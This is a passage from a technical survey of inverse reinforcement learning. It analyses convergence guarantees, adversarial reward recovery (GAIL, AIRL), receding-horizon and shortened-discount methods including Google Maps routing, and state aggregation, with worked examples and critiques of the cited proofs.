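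The two-timescale condition requires the policy to converge faster than the reward moves. For a run of K rounds, Zeng and colleagues set the step size to α₀/K^σ, with σ between 0 and 1. Their bound on the average squared gradient has one term of order K^(−σ), which is large when the reward moves too fast for the policy, and another of order K^(σ−1), which is large when the reward barely moves. The best compromise is σ = 1/2, which makes both terms of order 1/√K. Bringing the average squared gradient down to ε then takes on the order of ε⁻² rounds, so reducing it by another factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds.

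The proof also assumes that, under any policy, the agent can get from every state to every other state. An absorbing goal such as G violates this assumption.

### Stationary points and global optima

A small gradient means that the algorithm has reached a nearly stationary point of the likelihood. If the reward is linear in its parameters, any stationary point is a global optimum, because the log-likelihood is concave. The log-likelihood is the demonstrator's average total reward minus the soft value of the starting state, which is the largest total of reward and entropy that any policy can achieve. For each policy, this total is linear in the reward, and the maximum of linear functions is convex, so subtracting it gives a concave function.

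This argument fails for a neural network because the reward is no longer linear in θ. Suppose the reward for entering G is max(0, θ), the output of a single rectified linear unit. Any negative θ gives a reward of zero, and small changes to θ have no effect. The gradient is zero, even though the soft-optimal policy goes from B only 17% of the time and the demonstrator does so 90% of the time. A smoothed version of the unit would satisfy the theorem's assumptions and still be almost flat there, so this would count as convergence under the guarantee.

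Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, prove global convergence for very wide two-layer networks. Their algorithm takes one step of soft Q-learning per reward update and does not need accurate Q-values, a requirement they consider unrealistic in practice. They also point out that the SAC version of ML-IRL has no convergence guarantee. Their bound on the number of steps is of order ε⁻⁸, so halving the target error ε multiplies the bound by 256.

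Even a global optimum may be one of many equivalent rewards. If the reward class allows potential shaping, the starting point and the random samples determine which one the algorithm returns.

### ML-IRL in simulated robotics

Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on standard walking and running tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using a single demonstrated trajectory per task. They tested one version that learns a reward depending only on the state and another whose reward also depends on the action. The strongest competing method was usually *f-IRL* (2020), which learns a state-only reward by matching how often the demonstrator visits each state. The table gives average scores under the true reward.

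| Task | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state-only | ML-IRL, state-action | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

The better version of ML-IRL beat f-IRL by 1 to 9%, but choosing the better of two versions after seeing the results biases the comparison in its favor. IQ-Learn's scores for Ant and Humanoid come from its original paper because Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce them.

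They also learned a reward from a healthy simulated ant and used it to train an ant with two disabled legs. Training with the state-only ML-IRL reward gave a score of 188, about 59% of the 320 reached with the true reward. The scores for the other methods were 156 for f-IRL, 130 for the adversarial method AIRL and −1 for IQ-Learn. The AIRL figure, 130.3, matches the one in the original AIRL paper, which used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the comparison may not be like for like.

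### Discriminators as rewards

Adversarial methods had alternated between reward and policy updates for years before ML-IRL. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the learner's. The learner receives a reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator, and training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the learner's policy.

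Suppose that the demonstrator goes from B with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.5, and that both visit B equally often. The best discriminator gives "go" a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 of coming from the demonstrator, and "stay" a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17. The learner therefore gets a higher reward for going, so it goes more often. Once it also goes with probability 0.9, the discriminator's output is 0.5 for both actions. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that GAIL's discriminator is therefore useless as a reward at convergence. A new agent trained on it would get the same reward for everything.

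Their own method, AIRL, builds the learner's known action probabilities into the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

Only f is learned. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s), so maximising it means maximising f plus entropy. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is again 0.5 everywhere and carries no information, but this now requires f = log π(a|s), so f still contains the demonstrator's soft advantages.

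As a reward, log π(a|s) only restates the policy, so Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is meant to learn the reward, and h is meant to absorb the shaping. After training, the user keeps g and discards h.

### When the split recovers the true reward

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h the soft value function up to a constant, if all of the following hold:

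- The true reward depends only on the current state, and so does g.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The environment is decomposable, meaning that a chain of links connects all states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state.
- Training reaches the exact optimum.

With certain outcomes, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting this equal to f and rearranging gives

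g(s) − r(s) + V(s) − h(s) = γ · [V(s′) − h(s′)].

The left side does not depend on s′, so V − h must have the same value in every state that the agent can reach from s. Decomposability extends this to all states, so V − h is constant, and therefore g − r is too.

The three-state example is decomposable if G is a state where the agent can only remain. For the demonstrator with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, the split gives g = −2.01 in A, −2.55 in B and 0 in G, up to a constant. Under this reward, the agent loses at least 2 per step until it reaches G. But in this environment, a state-only reward can explain any pair of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so if the true reward depended on actions, AIRL would still fit the behaviour perfectly and return the wrong reward.

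Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in an environment with 16 states and random transition matrices, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered this reward when g depended only on the state. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and after the transitions changed, an agent trained on that reward did little better than chance.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why the argument fails when outcomes are random. The soft advantage contains the average value of the next state, while f contains h for the one state that followed. At the optimum, f must equal log π(a|s) whichever state follows. This is possible under the split only if h is the same for all possible outcomes of an action, but the true value function usually differs between them. Even if f used the average of h, recovering the reward would require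 an extra condition on the transitions, because different potentials can have the same average under every action.

### Later criticisms of AIRL

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three criticisms of AIRL: it imitates poorly, its rewards transfer poorly when SAC trains the policy, and the proof that it recovers the reward is unsatisfactory.

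The evidence on imitation is mixed. With 50 demonstrations per task, Fu and colleagues found that AIRL performed about as well as GAIL. With one demonstration, Zeng and colleagues got such poor results from AIRL, even after careful tuning, that they left it out of their MuJoCo table. Zhang, Liu and colleagues recommend SAC for imitation, with several policy updates after each discriminator update so that the discriminator does not overfit. The policy then lags less behind the discriminator, but training requires more computation.

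They also argue that SAC's entropy bonus adds an unwanted term to the recovered reward, one that depends on the policy and hence on the original environment. Their derivation assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward alone while the learner also maximises entropy. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal with the same entropy weight, the extra term cancels, so the problem is a mismatch between the demonstrator and the model. Their remedy is to recover the reward with PPO and use SAC only in the new environment, which makes sense when the demonstrator is close to optimal.

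They object to the proof using an example environment with three states. From the middle state, the agent moves to each state with probability 1/3, and it can never leave the other two. The environment is decomposable, but they show that g can differ from the true reward by more than a constant. However, they average the transitions over the demonstrator's actions, which discards information about what each action does. If the middle state has three actions that each lead to a different state for certain, V − h must be equal in all three states, and the original theorem holds. The example is a problem only when individual actions have random outcomes, and the theorem already excludes that case.

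Fu and colleagues describe a more practical difficulty in an appendix. The discriminator trains on the learner's recent behaviour, so the reward can lose the signals it gave to earlier policies. By the end of training, the reward may correctly rank only actions close to the demonstrator's, whereas a new agent starting from scratch behaves quite differently. They reduced the problem by including samples from the previous 20 rounds in the discriminator's training data.

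### Limiting each change to the reward

Another way to handle the lag is to restrict how far the reward can move in one round. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, start from the current reward and its soft-optimal policy. They predict the log-likelihood of a new reward by assuming that the policy stays the same, and prove that

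true log-likelihood ≥ predicted log-likelihood − C · ε,

where ε is the largest change in the reward of any state and action. If each round chooses the reward that maximises the right-hand side, the likelihood of the demonstrations can never fall.

This guarantee assumes an exact soft-optimal policy for every candidate reward. It therefore applies to nested-loop methods but not to single-loop methods, which save computation by updating the reward before the policy has converged.

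A more serious problem is that the constant C makes the penalty for changing the reward larger than any possible gain. A policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so changing rewards by at most ε improves the prediction by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The penalty is Cε, and C is at least 2|A|/(1 − γ)², so the penalty is always larger. The best choice is therefore always to leave the reward unchanged, and the likelihood never falls because the reward never changes. In the three-state example with rewards bounded by 20, C is about 1.7 million, while raising w by 1 can improve the prediction by at most 0.868. Chen, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and that methods of this kind can stall. A penalty on ε² would avoid the problem, because for small changes the error in the prediction is proportional to ε².

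The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with an adjustable coefficient. It runs several rounds of SAC, then takes several gradient steps on the reward with a penalty on the total change. The coefficient rises for the next round if the reward moves much further than a target distance, and falls if it moves much less. This does not preserve the guarantee, but it is a sensible way to keep the reward from changing faster than the policy can adapt.

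PIRO had the highest score on eight of nine simulated tasks. On Ant it scored 5,967, compared with 5,383 for ML-IRL and 5,926 for the demonstrator. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, it scored 254, well above the other methods but far below the demonstrator's 1,063. Each PIRO iteration took 96 to 178 seconds, about the same as ML-IRL and much longer than AIRL's 5 to 8 seconds. PIRO can therefore take less time than ML-IRL only if it needs fewer iterations.

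The comparisons depend heavily on tuning. In these tests f-IRL scored 980 on Ant, while Zeng and colleagues had reported 4,572 with the same demonstrations. Also, the scores measure how well the learned policy imitates the expert, which is only weak evidence about the quality of the recovered reward.

### Updating after every demonstration sample

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that has to infer an opponent's goals while watching it, such as an aircraft inferring what a radar is maximising. The method, RDIRL, updates the reward each time new demonstrated behaviour arrives, without storing earlier behaviour.

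The maximum entropy likelihood is awkward for this purpose because it contains the logarithm of an average over many sampled trajectories. Ghanem and colleagues replace its negative, the loss to be minimised, with an upper bound. Apart from constants, the bound is the learner's average reward minus the demonstrator's, which is a sum of separate terms that the method can process one at a time. Each update multiplies the gradient of the newest term by a matrix P, which acts as the step size:

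P_new = [ (P_old + Q)⁻¹ + H ]⁻¹.

H is the difference between the second derivatives of the demonstrator's and the learner's terms, and Q is a small fixed matrix that keeps P from shrinking to zero.

Minimising an upper bound on the loss does not necessarily minimise the loss. If the policy in the three-state example stays random, the bound is −0.125w plus a constant, so it keeps falling as w grows, whereas the likelihood peaks near w = 19.6. Only the policy updates between reward updates can stop w from growing, so the method is at least as vulnerable to a lagging policy as ML-IRL.

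The step size can also grow when it should shrink. If the reward is linear in its parameters, H is zero and P grows by Q with every sample. With the settings that Ghanem and colleagues used, P would double after 100 samples. ML-IRL's guarantee relies on small reward steps, and RDIRL has no comparable guarantee. RDIRL's main theorem derives the update formula but does not prove that the estimates converge or that the resulting reward explains the demonstrator's behavior.

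In the experiments, RDIRL learned faster than the other methods. Averaged over all training episodes, it achieved 68% of the demonstrator's score on Mountain Car, while no other method exceeded 25%. On Half-Cheetah it achieved 50%, and the others had negative scores. However, every method had to use the same sampling-based planner instead of its usual reinforcement learning algorithm. With this planner, ML-IRL scored −32% on Half-Cheetah, although it had reached 88% with SAC in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

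The radar experiment is more informative about the reward, because Ghanem and colleagues ran the radar using the reward each method had learned and scored its performance with the true reward. RDIRL averaged 925, compared with 423 for the next best method. The network had a single layer of 128 units. The number of entries in the matrix P is the square of the number of parameters, so a network with a million parameters would need a trillion entries, and the method would have to approximate them.

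## Planning over a shorter horizon or a compressed problem

A single-loop method starts with a poor policy, but that policy accounts for distant rewards and improves during training. Planning only H steps ahead ignores all rewards after step H, however long training lasts. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, with a discount of 0.99, a full solution takes 688 sweeps and a 10-step plan takes 10. With the shorter plan, the recovered reward has to guide the agent towards anything more than 10 steps away.

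### What a short-sighted planner needs

A receding-horizon planner finds the best plan for the next H steps, takes the first action, and plans again from the state it reaches. With H = 1, it compares only immediate rewards. In the three-state example, the planner moves from B to G because entering G gives a reward of 1. In A, both actions give 0, so the rewards don't favour leaving. The demonstrator's true reward therefore fails to explain the demonstrator's behaviour when H = 1.

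Suppose the reward depends only on the state in which a step ends. To explain the behaviour at depth 1, the reward must be higher for B than for A, and higher for G than for B. The values 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for G meet this condition. These are the Q-values of the original problem, so the reward now includes the value of later steps, which the depth-1 planner does not compute.

At depth 2, a plan from A can reach G, and the original reward is enough. But the reward that worked at depth 1 now fails. From B, going at once gives 1, while staying once and then going gives 0.9 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.8. The planner therefore stays, and because the choice is the same at every step, it never leaves. A full planner also stays, because staying in B forever has a return of 9.

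| Reward for ending a step in A, B, G | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Full planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | Undecided in A | Reaches G | Reaches G |
| 0.81, 0.9, 1 | Reaches G | Stops in B | Stops in B |
| −2, −1, 0 | Reaches G | Reaches G | Reaches G |

The last reward ranks the actions correctly at every planning depth because staying is always penalized. A learner that plans one step ahead cannot distinguish it from the reward above it, since both rank the actions correctly at that depth. The learner may therefore return a reward that explains the demonstrator's behavior only when paired with the short-horizon planner.

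In a corridor of n steps, a planner with depth H moves aimlessly until it is within H steps of the goal, unless the reward guides it there. If staying in place gives zero reward and only forward steps can be rewarded, every stretch of H steps must contain at least one rewarded step, so the corridor needs at least n/H of them, rounded up. A 100-step corridor needs at least 10 rewarded steps at depth 10 and 100 at depth 1, although the task itself has only one. If the agent can also step back, the reward must penalize backward steps, as potential shaping does.

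### From imitation to full IRL

*Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (MacGlashan and Littman, 2015) varies the planning horizon to move between behavioural cloning, which trains a classifier to copy the demonstrator's actions, and ordinary IRL. Horizon 0 is equivalent to behavioural cloning, because the reward is a separate score for each action in each state and the agent picks the action with the highest score. At horizon 1, the reward scores the next state, so the agent needs to know where each action leads. A horizon long enough to reach the goal gives ordinary IRL.

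The test used a 30 by 30 grid with coloured cells and four demonstrations. The demonstrator's reward was 1 for blue cells, −10 for red, green and purple cells, and 0 for the rest. The table gives the number of obstacles the agent hit on its way to the goal.

| Method | New start 1 | New start 2 | Moved goal | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (cloning) | 1 | 4 | Failed | 0.27 s |
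| Horizon 0 | Failed | Failed | Failed | 0.40 s |
| Horizon 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 s |
| Horizon 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 s |
| Horizon 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

A little lookahead was enough to reach the goal every time, but the methods also differed in the features their rewards could use. At horizon 45, the reward could use only the colour of the cell. At shorter horizons, it could also use the distance to the nearest cell of each colour, so it could increase as the agent approached the goal. At horizon 6, the recovered reward looked more like the true value function than the true reward. It still worked after the goal moved because it used the distance to the nearest blue cell. A reward for fixed positions would have led the agent to the old goal.

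On a lunar landing game with five actions, training took 1.67 seconds at horizon 1, 4.15 seconds at horizon 3 and 29.5 seconds at horizon 5. The longer horizons reduced the number of steps needed to land from a difficult start from 242 to 115 and then to 72.

In Mountain Car, MacGlashan and Littman gave the learner one demonstration that started high on the back slope and drove straight out of the valley, without the rocking needed to escape from the bottom. Cloning failed, but the agent with horizon 1 escaped in 147 steps. The learned reward was higher on the back slope at low speeds because the demonstrator had started there slowly. The agent therefore backed up, which happened to be what the task required, but the reward misrepresented why the demonstrator was on that slope.

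*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) applied the idea to continuous control. Its method, RHIRL, learns a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. At each time step, it samples many K-step control sequences in a simulator and gives more weight to those with lower cost. It compares the resulting states with K steps of the demonstrations, adjusts the cost, and moves one step forward. The simulator must be able to restart from any state along the way.

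Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with a task length of 1,000 steps. When the learner looked only 5 steps ahead (K = 5), its score levelled off at 1,100. At K = 20, it reached 3,072 and passed 3,000 within a million simulator steps. At K = 100, it reached 3,083 but took more than ten times as many steps to settle above 3,000. The demonstrator scored 3,222. Looking 20 steps ahead is probably enough here because hopping is repetitive and a stumble shows up quickly.

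Without noise in the controls, RHIRL did about as well as f-IRL on four of six tasks and much better on the other two. On a car-racing task with image input, it reached 40% of the demonstrator's score, while f-IRL reached 9%. Its advantage was larger with control noise, which its model takes into account.

Xu, Gao and Hsu also prove that if every K-step match has an error below ε, measured by KL divergence, the distributions of visited states differ by less than T√(ε/2) over a task of T steps. This difference cannot exceed 1, so for Hopper the bound is informative only if ε is below two in a million. They contrast this linear growth with behavioural cloning, where the gap in total reward between learner and expert can grow with T². But total reward is T times the average reward per step, so a state error that grows with T also allows a gap in total reward that grows with T².

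The theorem concerns behaviour and does not establish what the learned cost means. Xu, Gao and Hsu warn that local optimisation may make the learned cost specific to the optimiser, and they leave tests with other optimisers to future work. The three-state example is a small case of this, since its depth-1 reward fails when the planner looks two steps ahead.

### Does a shorter horizon give better results?

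*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) argues that a short horizon can improve accuracy as well as speed. The "effective horizon" here is the horizon or discount used for learning, which is unrelated to Laidlaw and colleagues' measure of the same name. The paper argues that when there are few demonstrations, a learner with a long horizon overfits because it can choose from too many policies.

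Their main theorem bounds the loss from using a learning discount g when the true discount is γ. The loss is the largest gap, over all states, between the demonstrator's value and the learned policy's value. With N recorded state-action pairs and rewards between 0 and R, it is at most

2R/(1 − g)² · √( log(|S||Π|/2δ) / 2N ) + R(γ − g) / ((1 − γ)(1 − g))

with probability 1 − δ. Π is the set of policies that are optimal at discount g for some allowed reward. The first term represents overfitting and grows with g. The second represents short-sightedness and vanishes when g reaches γ. An intermediate discount should therefore be best.

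The experiments used four kinds of task, with 10 random environments for each:

- a 10 by 10 grid with 4 goals
- a 15 by 15 grid with 6 goals
- a 10 by 10 Objectworld with a reward that was linear in the features of nearby objects
- the same Objectworld with a nonlinear reward

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu ran a version of Ng and Russell's linear program at 20 different discounts on four tasks where the true discount was 0.99. For each discount, they counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator. The discount with the fewest such states was below 0.99 in all four tasks and for every amount of data. They also held back a fifth of the data to choose a discount by cross-validation, and the chosen discount did almost as well as the best one. They found similar results with maximum entropy IRL when they shortened its horizon from the true value of 20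 steps.

The experiments compared actions and did not measure how close the recovered rewards were to the true ones. A planner with a short horizon can reproduce every action using a reward that mostly rewards steps along the way to the goal. A reward learned with a discount factor of 0.6, for example, is not guaranteed to work for a planner that uses 0.99. The error count also gives an action slightly worse than the demonstrator's the same weight as a disastrous one.

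The experimental results also differ from the theory when data are scarce. According to the bound, the horizon should be shorter when there are less data, but the best discount factor was high when data were scarcest, fell as data were added, and then rose again. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu explain the high starting point by saying that a long horizon helps the learner extrapolate to unvisited states. That is plausible, but the overfitting term does not include this benefit.

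### Problems in the argument

The bound is too loose to be useful for choosing a discount in these tasks. No policy's loss can exceed 100, and with 100 states, 100 recorded pairs, rewards of at most 1 and a 5% failure probability, the bound never falls below 99.3, even if Π contains only one policy.

The first term has a more basic problem. To derive it, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu estimate the demonstrator's policy by taking the most frequent recorded action in each state and leaving unvisited states blank. Their error term is positive only where this estimate contains an action that the demonstrator would not take. But their demonstrator is deterministic, so the estimate never contains such an action. They calculate that the error is zero on average, and since it cannot be negative, it is always zero. The overfitting term then disappears, and the remaining term favours the true discount.

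A real learner goes wrong in unvisited states, because many rewards, including the true one, fit the recorded actions but imply different actions there. The proof bounds the distance from the true reward to the nearest reward that fits, but an algorithm may return a different reward that fits. The dependence on N is also doubtful, because the concentration inequality in the appendix gives an error threshold that grows with √N, while the main theorem uses one that shrinks as 1/√N.

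The count of policies has a separate flaw. According to the theorem, if the allowed rewards are those with a single best immediate action in each state, only one policy can be optimal at discount zero. The appendix proves this for one fixed reward, but different rewards can have different best actions, so every deterministic policy is optimal for some allowed reward. A reward of 0 for a policy's chosen actions and −1 for all others makes that policy optimal at every discount, so the number of policies is |A|^|S| whatever the horizon. The theorem's claim would hold for the whole class only if all allowed rewards had the same best immediate action in each state, and the learner does not know that action in advance.

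The counting argument comes from Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. It is sound in their setting, which is ordinary planning with a known reward and transition probabilities estimated from data. With the reward fixed and the transitions free to vary, the number of possible optimal policies rises from 1 at discount zero to at least |A|^(|S|−2) at high discounts. They warn that if the reward could vary too, every policy could be optimal at every discount. In tests on 1,000 random environments, the best planning discount was often below the true one and rose with the amount of data. An IRL method that plans with estimated transitions may also benefit from a lower discount. With exact transitions there is no estimation error to overfit, and Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due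 to Shallow Planning*, identify properties of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from planning over too short a horizon.

The IRL experiments must therefore have another explanation. One possibility is that the linear program uses rewards that depend only on the state, which the theorem excludes because they are equal for all actions in a state. With these rewards, the horizon can limit the available policies, so the intuition about overfitting may be right even though the proof fails. Another possible explanation is how the program treats unvisited states. It computes values as if the future ended there, while the planner that later uses the reward continues past them. This mismatch grows with the discount factor.

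The maximum entropy tests have a simpler confound, because shorter horizons came with more varied data. For each horizon, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu collected new demonstrations of that length and kept the total number of recorded steps constant. With 100 steps in total, a horizon of 20 gives 5 random starting states, and a horizon of 5 gives 20 starting states.

### Routes in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) combined several ways to reduce computation on a road network with 200 million states, training on 110 million recorded trips. At this scale, recovering a reward is more practical than recovering a policy, because a policy table needs an entry for every combination of road segment, turn and destination, while one reward table works for all destinations. A fast search can then find the best route for each request.

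To fit the problem into memory, they divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel. Each recorded trip belonged to one region. Accuracy hardly depended on the size of the region, but it dropped when they applied one region's reward in another. Regional training therefore captures local preferences, but it shares no information between regions.

They also compressed the road graph in two ways. The program stores the same number of exits for every node, so a few complicated junctions waste space at all the simpler ones. The first method splits each complicated junction into several simpler nodes, which doesn't change the available routes. The second merges a node that has only one exit into the node that follows and adds up their features. This is exact for a linear reward but only approximate for a neural network. If the reward were minus the square of the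 length, for example, two segments of length 1 would have a total reward of -2 separately and -4 after merging. In a test region, the two methods together raised training speed from 0.373 to 0.993 steps per second, a factor of 2.7, with almost no effect on accuracy.

Barnes and colleagues got a smaller gain from better starting values. In maximum entropy IRL, the soft value of a node is the logarithm of a sum over all routes to the destination. The algorithm normally starts with a value only at the destination, and each sweep spreads the information by one road segment. Their version, MaxEnt++, starts each node at the reward of its single best route, which Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds with little computation. It trained 16% faster with no loss of accuracy. Like other warm starts, it leaves the converged solution unchanged.

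Their new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), also starts from the best-route values but performs only H soft sweeps. It models a driver who chooses probabilistically for the first H steps and then follows the best route. H = 0 gives an older method called maximum margin planning, H = 1 gives a form of Bayesian IRL, and an infinite H gives MaxEnt++. MacGlashan and Littman's method counts everything beyond the horizon as zero, whereas RHIP uses the best-route values there, so its reward does not have to indicate the way to the destination.

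The recovered reward still changes, because the model of the driver changes. In maximum entropy IRL, good alternatives raise the soft value however far ahead they are, while RHIP counts only those within the next H steps. With H = 10, RHIP was more accurate than maximum entropy IRL and trained 70% faster. The higher accuracy is consistent with Barnes and colleagues' suggestion that people weigh many routes nearby and simplify beyond that, but it does not prove it.

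Route accuracy is the share of suggested routes that exactly match the one the traveller took. With RHIP, it rose from 42.8% to 49.6% for driving worldwide (a 15.9% relative improvement) and from 44.8% to 55.6% for two-wheelers in nine test cities (24.1%). The baseline for these headline gains was travel times plus hand-tuned penalties, so they measure the benefit of IRL as a whole. RHIP's main advantage over the next-best IRL method is speed, as its accuracy gains over that method were only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers, with p-values of 0.051 and 0.122.

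The form of the reward mattered more. In the test cities, RHIP matched 45.5% of driving routes with a linear reward and 50.3% with a neural network plus a separate adjustment for every road segment. The largest adjustments often corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the learned adjustment cancelled the resulting penalty. Such corrections improve the routes, but they reflect errors in the map rather than drivers' preferences.

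Finite horizons also prevent the loss in maximum entropy IRL from becoming infinite, which can happen when rewards are close to zero. Suppose a traveller can circle back to the same junction in two ways, each with reward −c. There are 2ⁿ ways to circle n times, each with weight exp(−cn), so the sum over all routes is finite only if c exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. Barnes and colleagues managed the problem in their maximum entropy runs by carefully choosing the initialisation, learning rates and stopping rules.

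Several other ideas did not help:

- A standard eigenvector solver, Arnoldi iteration, was numerically unstable. Values shrink exponentially with distance from the destination, and the solver made large relative errors far away.
- Solving directly for expected visits was faster on graphs of up to about 10,000 nodes but not on larger ones.
- A sparse storage format that avoids the wasted space was 50 times slower in one test city.

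They also rejected choosing among the five or so routes the existing service returns, because the traveller's actual route is often not among them. A model trained in one region and used worldwide would not be able to have separate adjustments for each segment.

### When merging states hides a reward difference

Merging single-exit roads is a mild form of state aggregation, which treats a group of states as one. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) defines the merged state's reward as a weighted average of its members' rewards, so any difference in reward within the group is lost.

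*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy of schemes for merging states that Li and colleagues published in 2006. The strictest merges states only if they have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group of merged states. The loosest merges all states with the same optimal action. The strict test can be used in IRL, even though the rewards are unknown, if every candidate reward is a function of known features, because states with identical features then have equal rewards under every candidate. If their probabilities of moving to each group also match, merging them leaves every candidate's values unchanged, and the IRL loop returns the same reward with less computation.

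The loose test is easier to apply, because the demonstrations show which action to take. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a demonstrator in this way to compress the states, trading compression against performance. This is riskier when the goal is to recover a reward. In the three-state example, the demonstrator chooses "go" in both A and B. Merging the two states with equal weights gives "go" an average reward of 0.5, so the compressed reward no longer shows that all the reward comes from entering G. This loss can't be detected from the demonstrator's behaviour, which is the same in both states.

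Merging states with different best actions does more damage. Suppose a demonstrator always moves up in one cell and right in another, and visits both equally often. In the merged cell, it appears to choose each action half the time. A method based on action frequencies therefore estimates a Q-value difference of log(0.5/0.5) = 0, as if the demonstrator had no preference. Merging can also cause problems for a planner. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) gives an example in which coarse merging forces the agent to choose at random and can leave it stalled. Splitting the merged group removes the need for randomness.

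An approximate version of the strict test allows small differences. If transitions match exactly and rewards within a group differ by at most ε, planning with the averages can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 2, which is twice a single goal reward of 1.

Merging the segments of a road with no exits loses very little information about the reward. Moving some reward from one segment to the next is potential shaping, with a potential on the node between them, so route choices cannot reveal how the total is divided between the segments. Merging can still cause errors when a trip starts or ends partway along the road, because the reward may then be computed for the wrong distance.

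### Subgoals and local approximations

Subgoals split a long task into shorter ones. Placing a subgoal every 10 steps along a 100-step corridor gives ten planning problems with a horizon of 10. If each problem ends with a reward equal to the true value of the state it reaches, planning in pieces gives the same actions as planning the whole task. On a road network, Dijkstra's algorithm can compute a substitute for those values quickly. Giving every subgoal an arbitrary bonus avoids the calculation, but it rewards passing through certain places. The demonstrator may have wanted to visit them or may have had no other way to the goal.

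In continuous control, a common way to reduce computation is to approximate the problem near the demonstrated path with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. A single backward pass then finds the best small corrections. Xu, Gao and Hsu mention locally linear dynamics among the simplifications that earlier IRL methods needed, and their own method also samples only controls close to the current plan.

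A local method checks whether small changes would improve the demonstrator's path. Suppose a driver takes the road north of a lake. A reward that makes the southern road far better can still pass this test, because no small change to the northern route leads to the southern one. The demonstrator's path is then locally optimal under the recovered reward, but an agent with a global planner would take the southern road. Solving the full planning problem once, for the final reward, would reveal the error.

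## Starting the search from the demonstrator's states

A learner without a model of the environment has to solve each inner problem by trial and error, which may take an enormous number of attempts. Demonstrations could reduce that number because they show where the good states are. Ordinary IRL uses them to adjust the reward but ignores them when it searches for a policy.

### The cost of exploration

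Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, use a tree to show how many interactions this search can require. The learner picks one of |A| branches at each step and reaches a leaf after T steps. The demonstrator always takes the leftmost branch. Each allowed reward gives 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, so the learner gets no reward until it reaches that leaf. Ordinary IRL may need on the order of |A|^T interactions to find a policy that earns at least half the best possible total reward. With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves. Warm starts do not help, because the old values contain no information about a leaf the learner has never reached.

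This lower bound applies to the way IRL searches and does not hold for imitation in general. A single demonstration contains the whole path, so a learner could solve the tree without any interaction by copying the recorded actions. Interaction helps when the learner makes mistakes or the environment is noisy, because a learner that only copies does not learn how to recover.

### Resetting the learner

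Swamy and colleagues' first method, Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP), works backwards through the episode:

1. Place the learner in a state that the demonstrator visited at the last time step.
2. Try a random action, then follow the policies already chosen for later steps, if there are any.
3. After enough trials, choose the policy for this step whose results are hardest to distinguish from the demonstrator's under any allowed reward.
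4. Move one time step earlier and repeat.

In the 20-step tree, with the reward at the demonstrator's leaf, the learner needs to try only two actions at each level. That takes 420 steps in total, compared with up to 21 million for trying every leaf from the root.

The general guarantee is much weaker. For an error of ε, each time step needs on the order of

log(|Π||F|/δ) · T³|A|²/ε²

interactions, where Π is the set of policies, F is the set of allowed rewards and δ is the probability of failure. This is polynomial in T, but the powers are high. For the two-action tree with δ = 0.05, an error small enough to guarantee half the best total makes the bound larger than exhaustive search until T reaches about 50, even without its constant factor.

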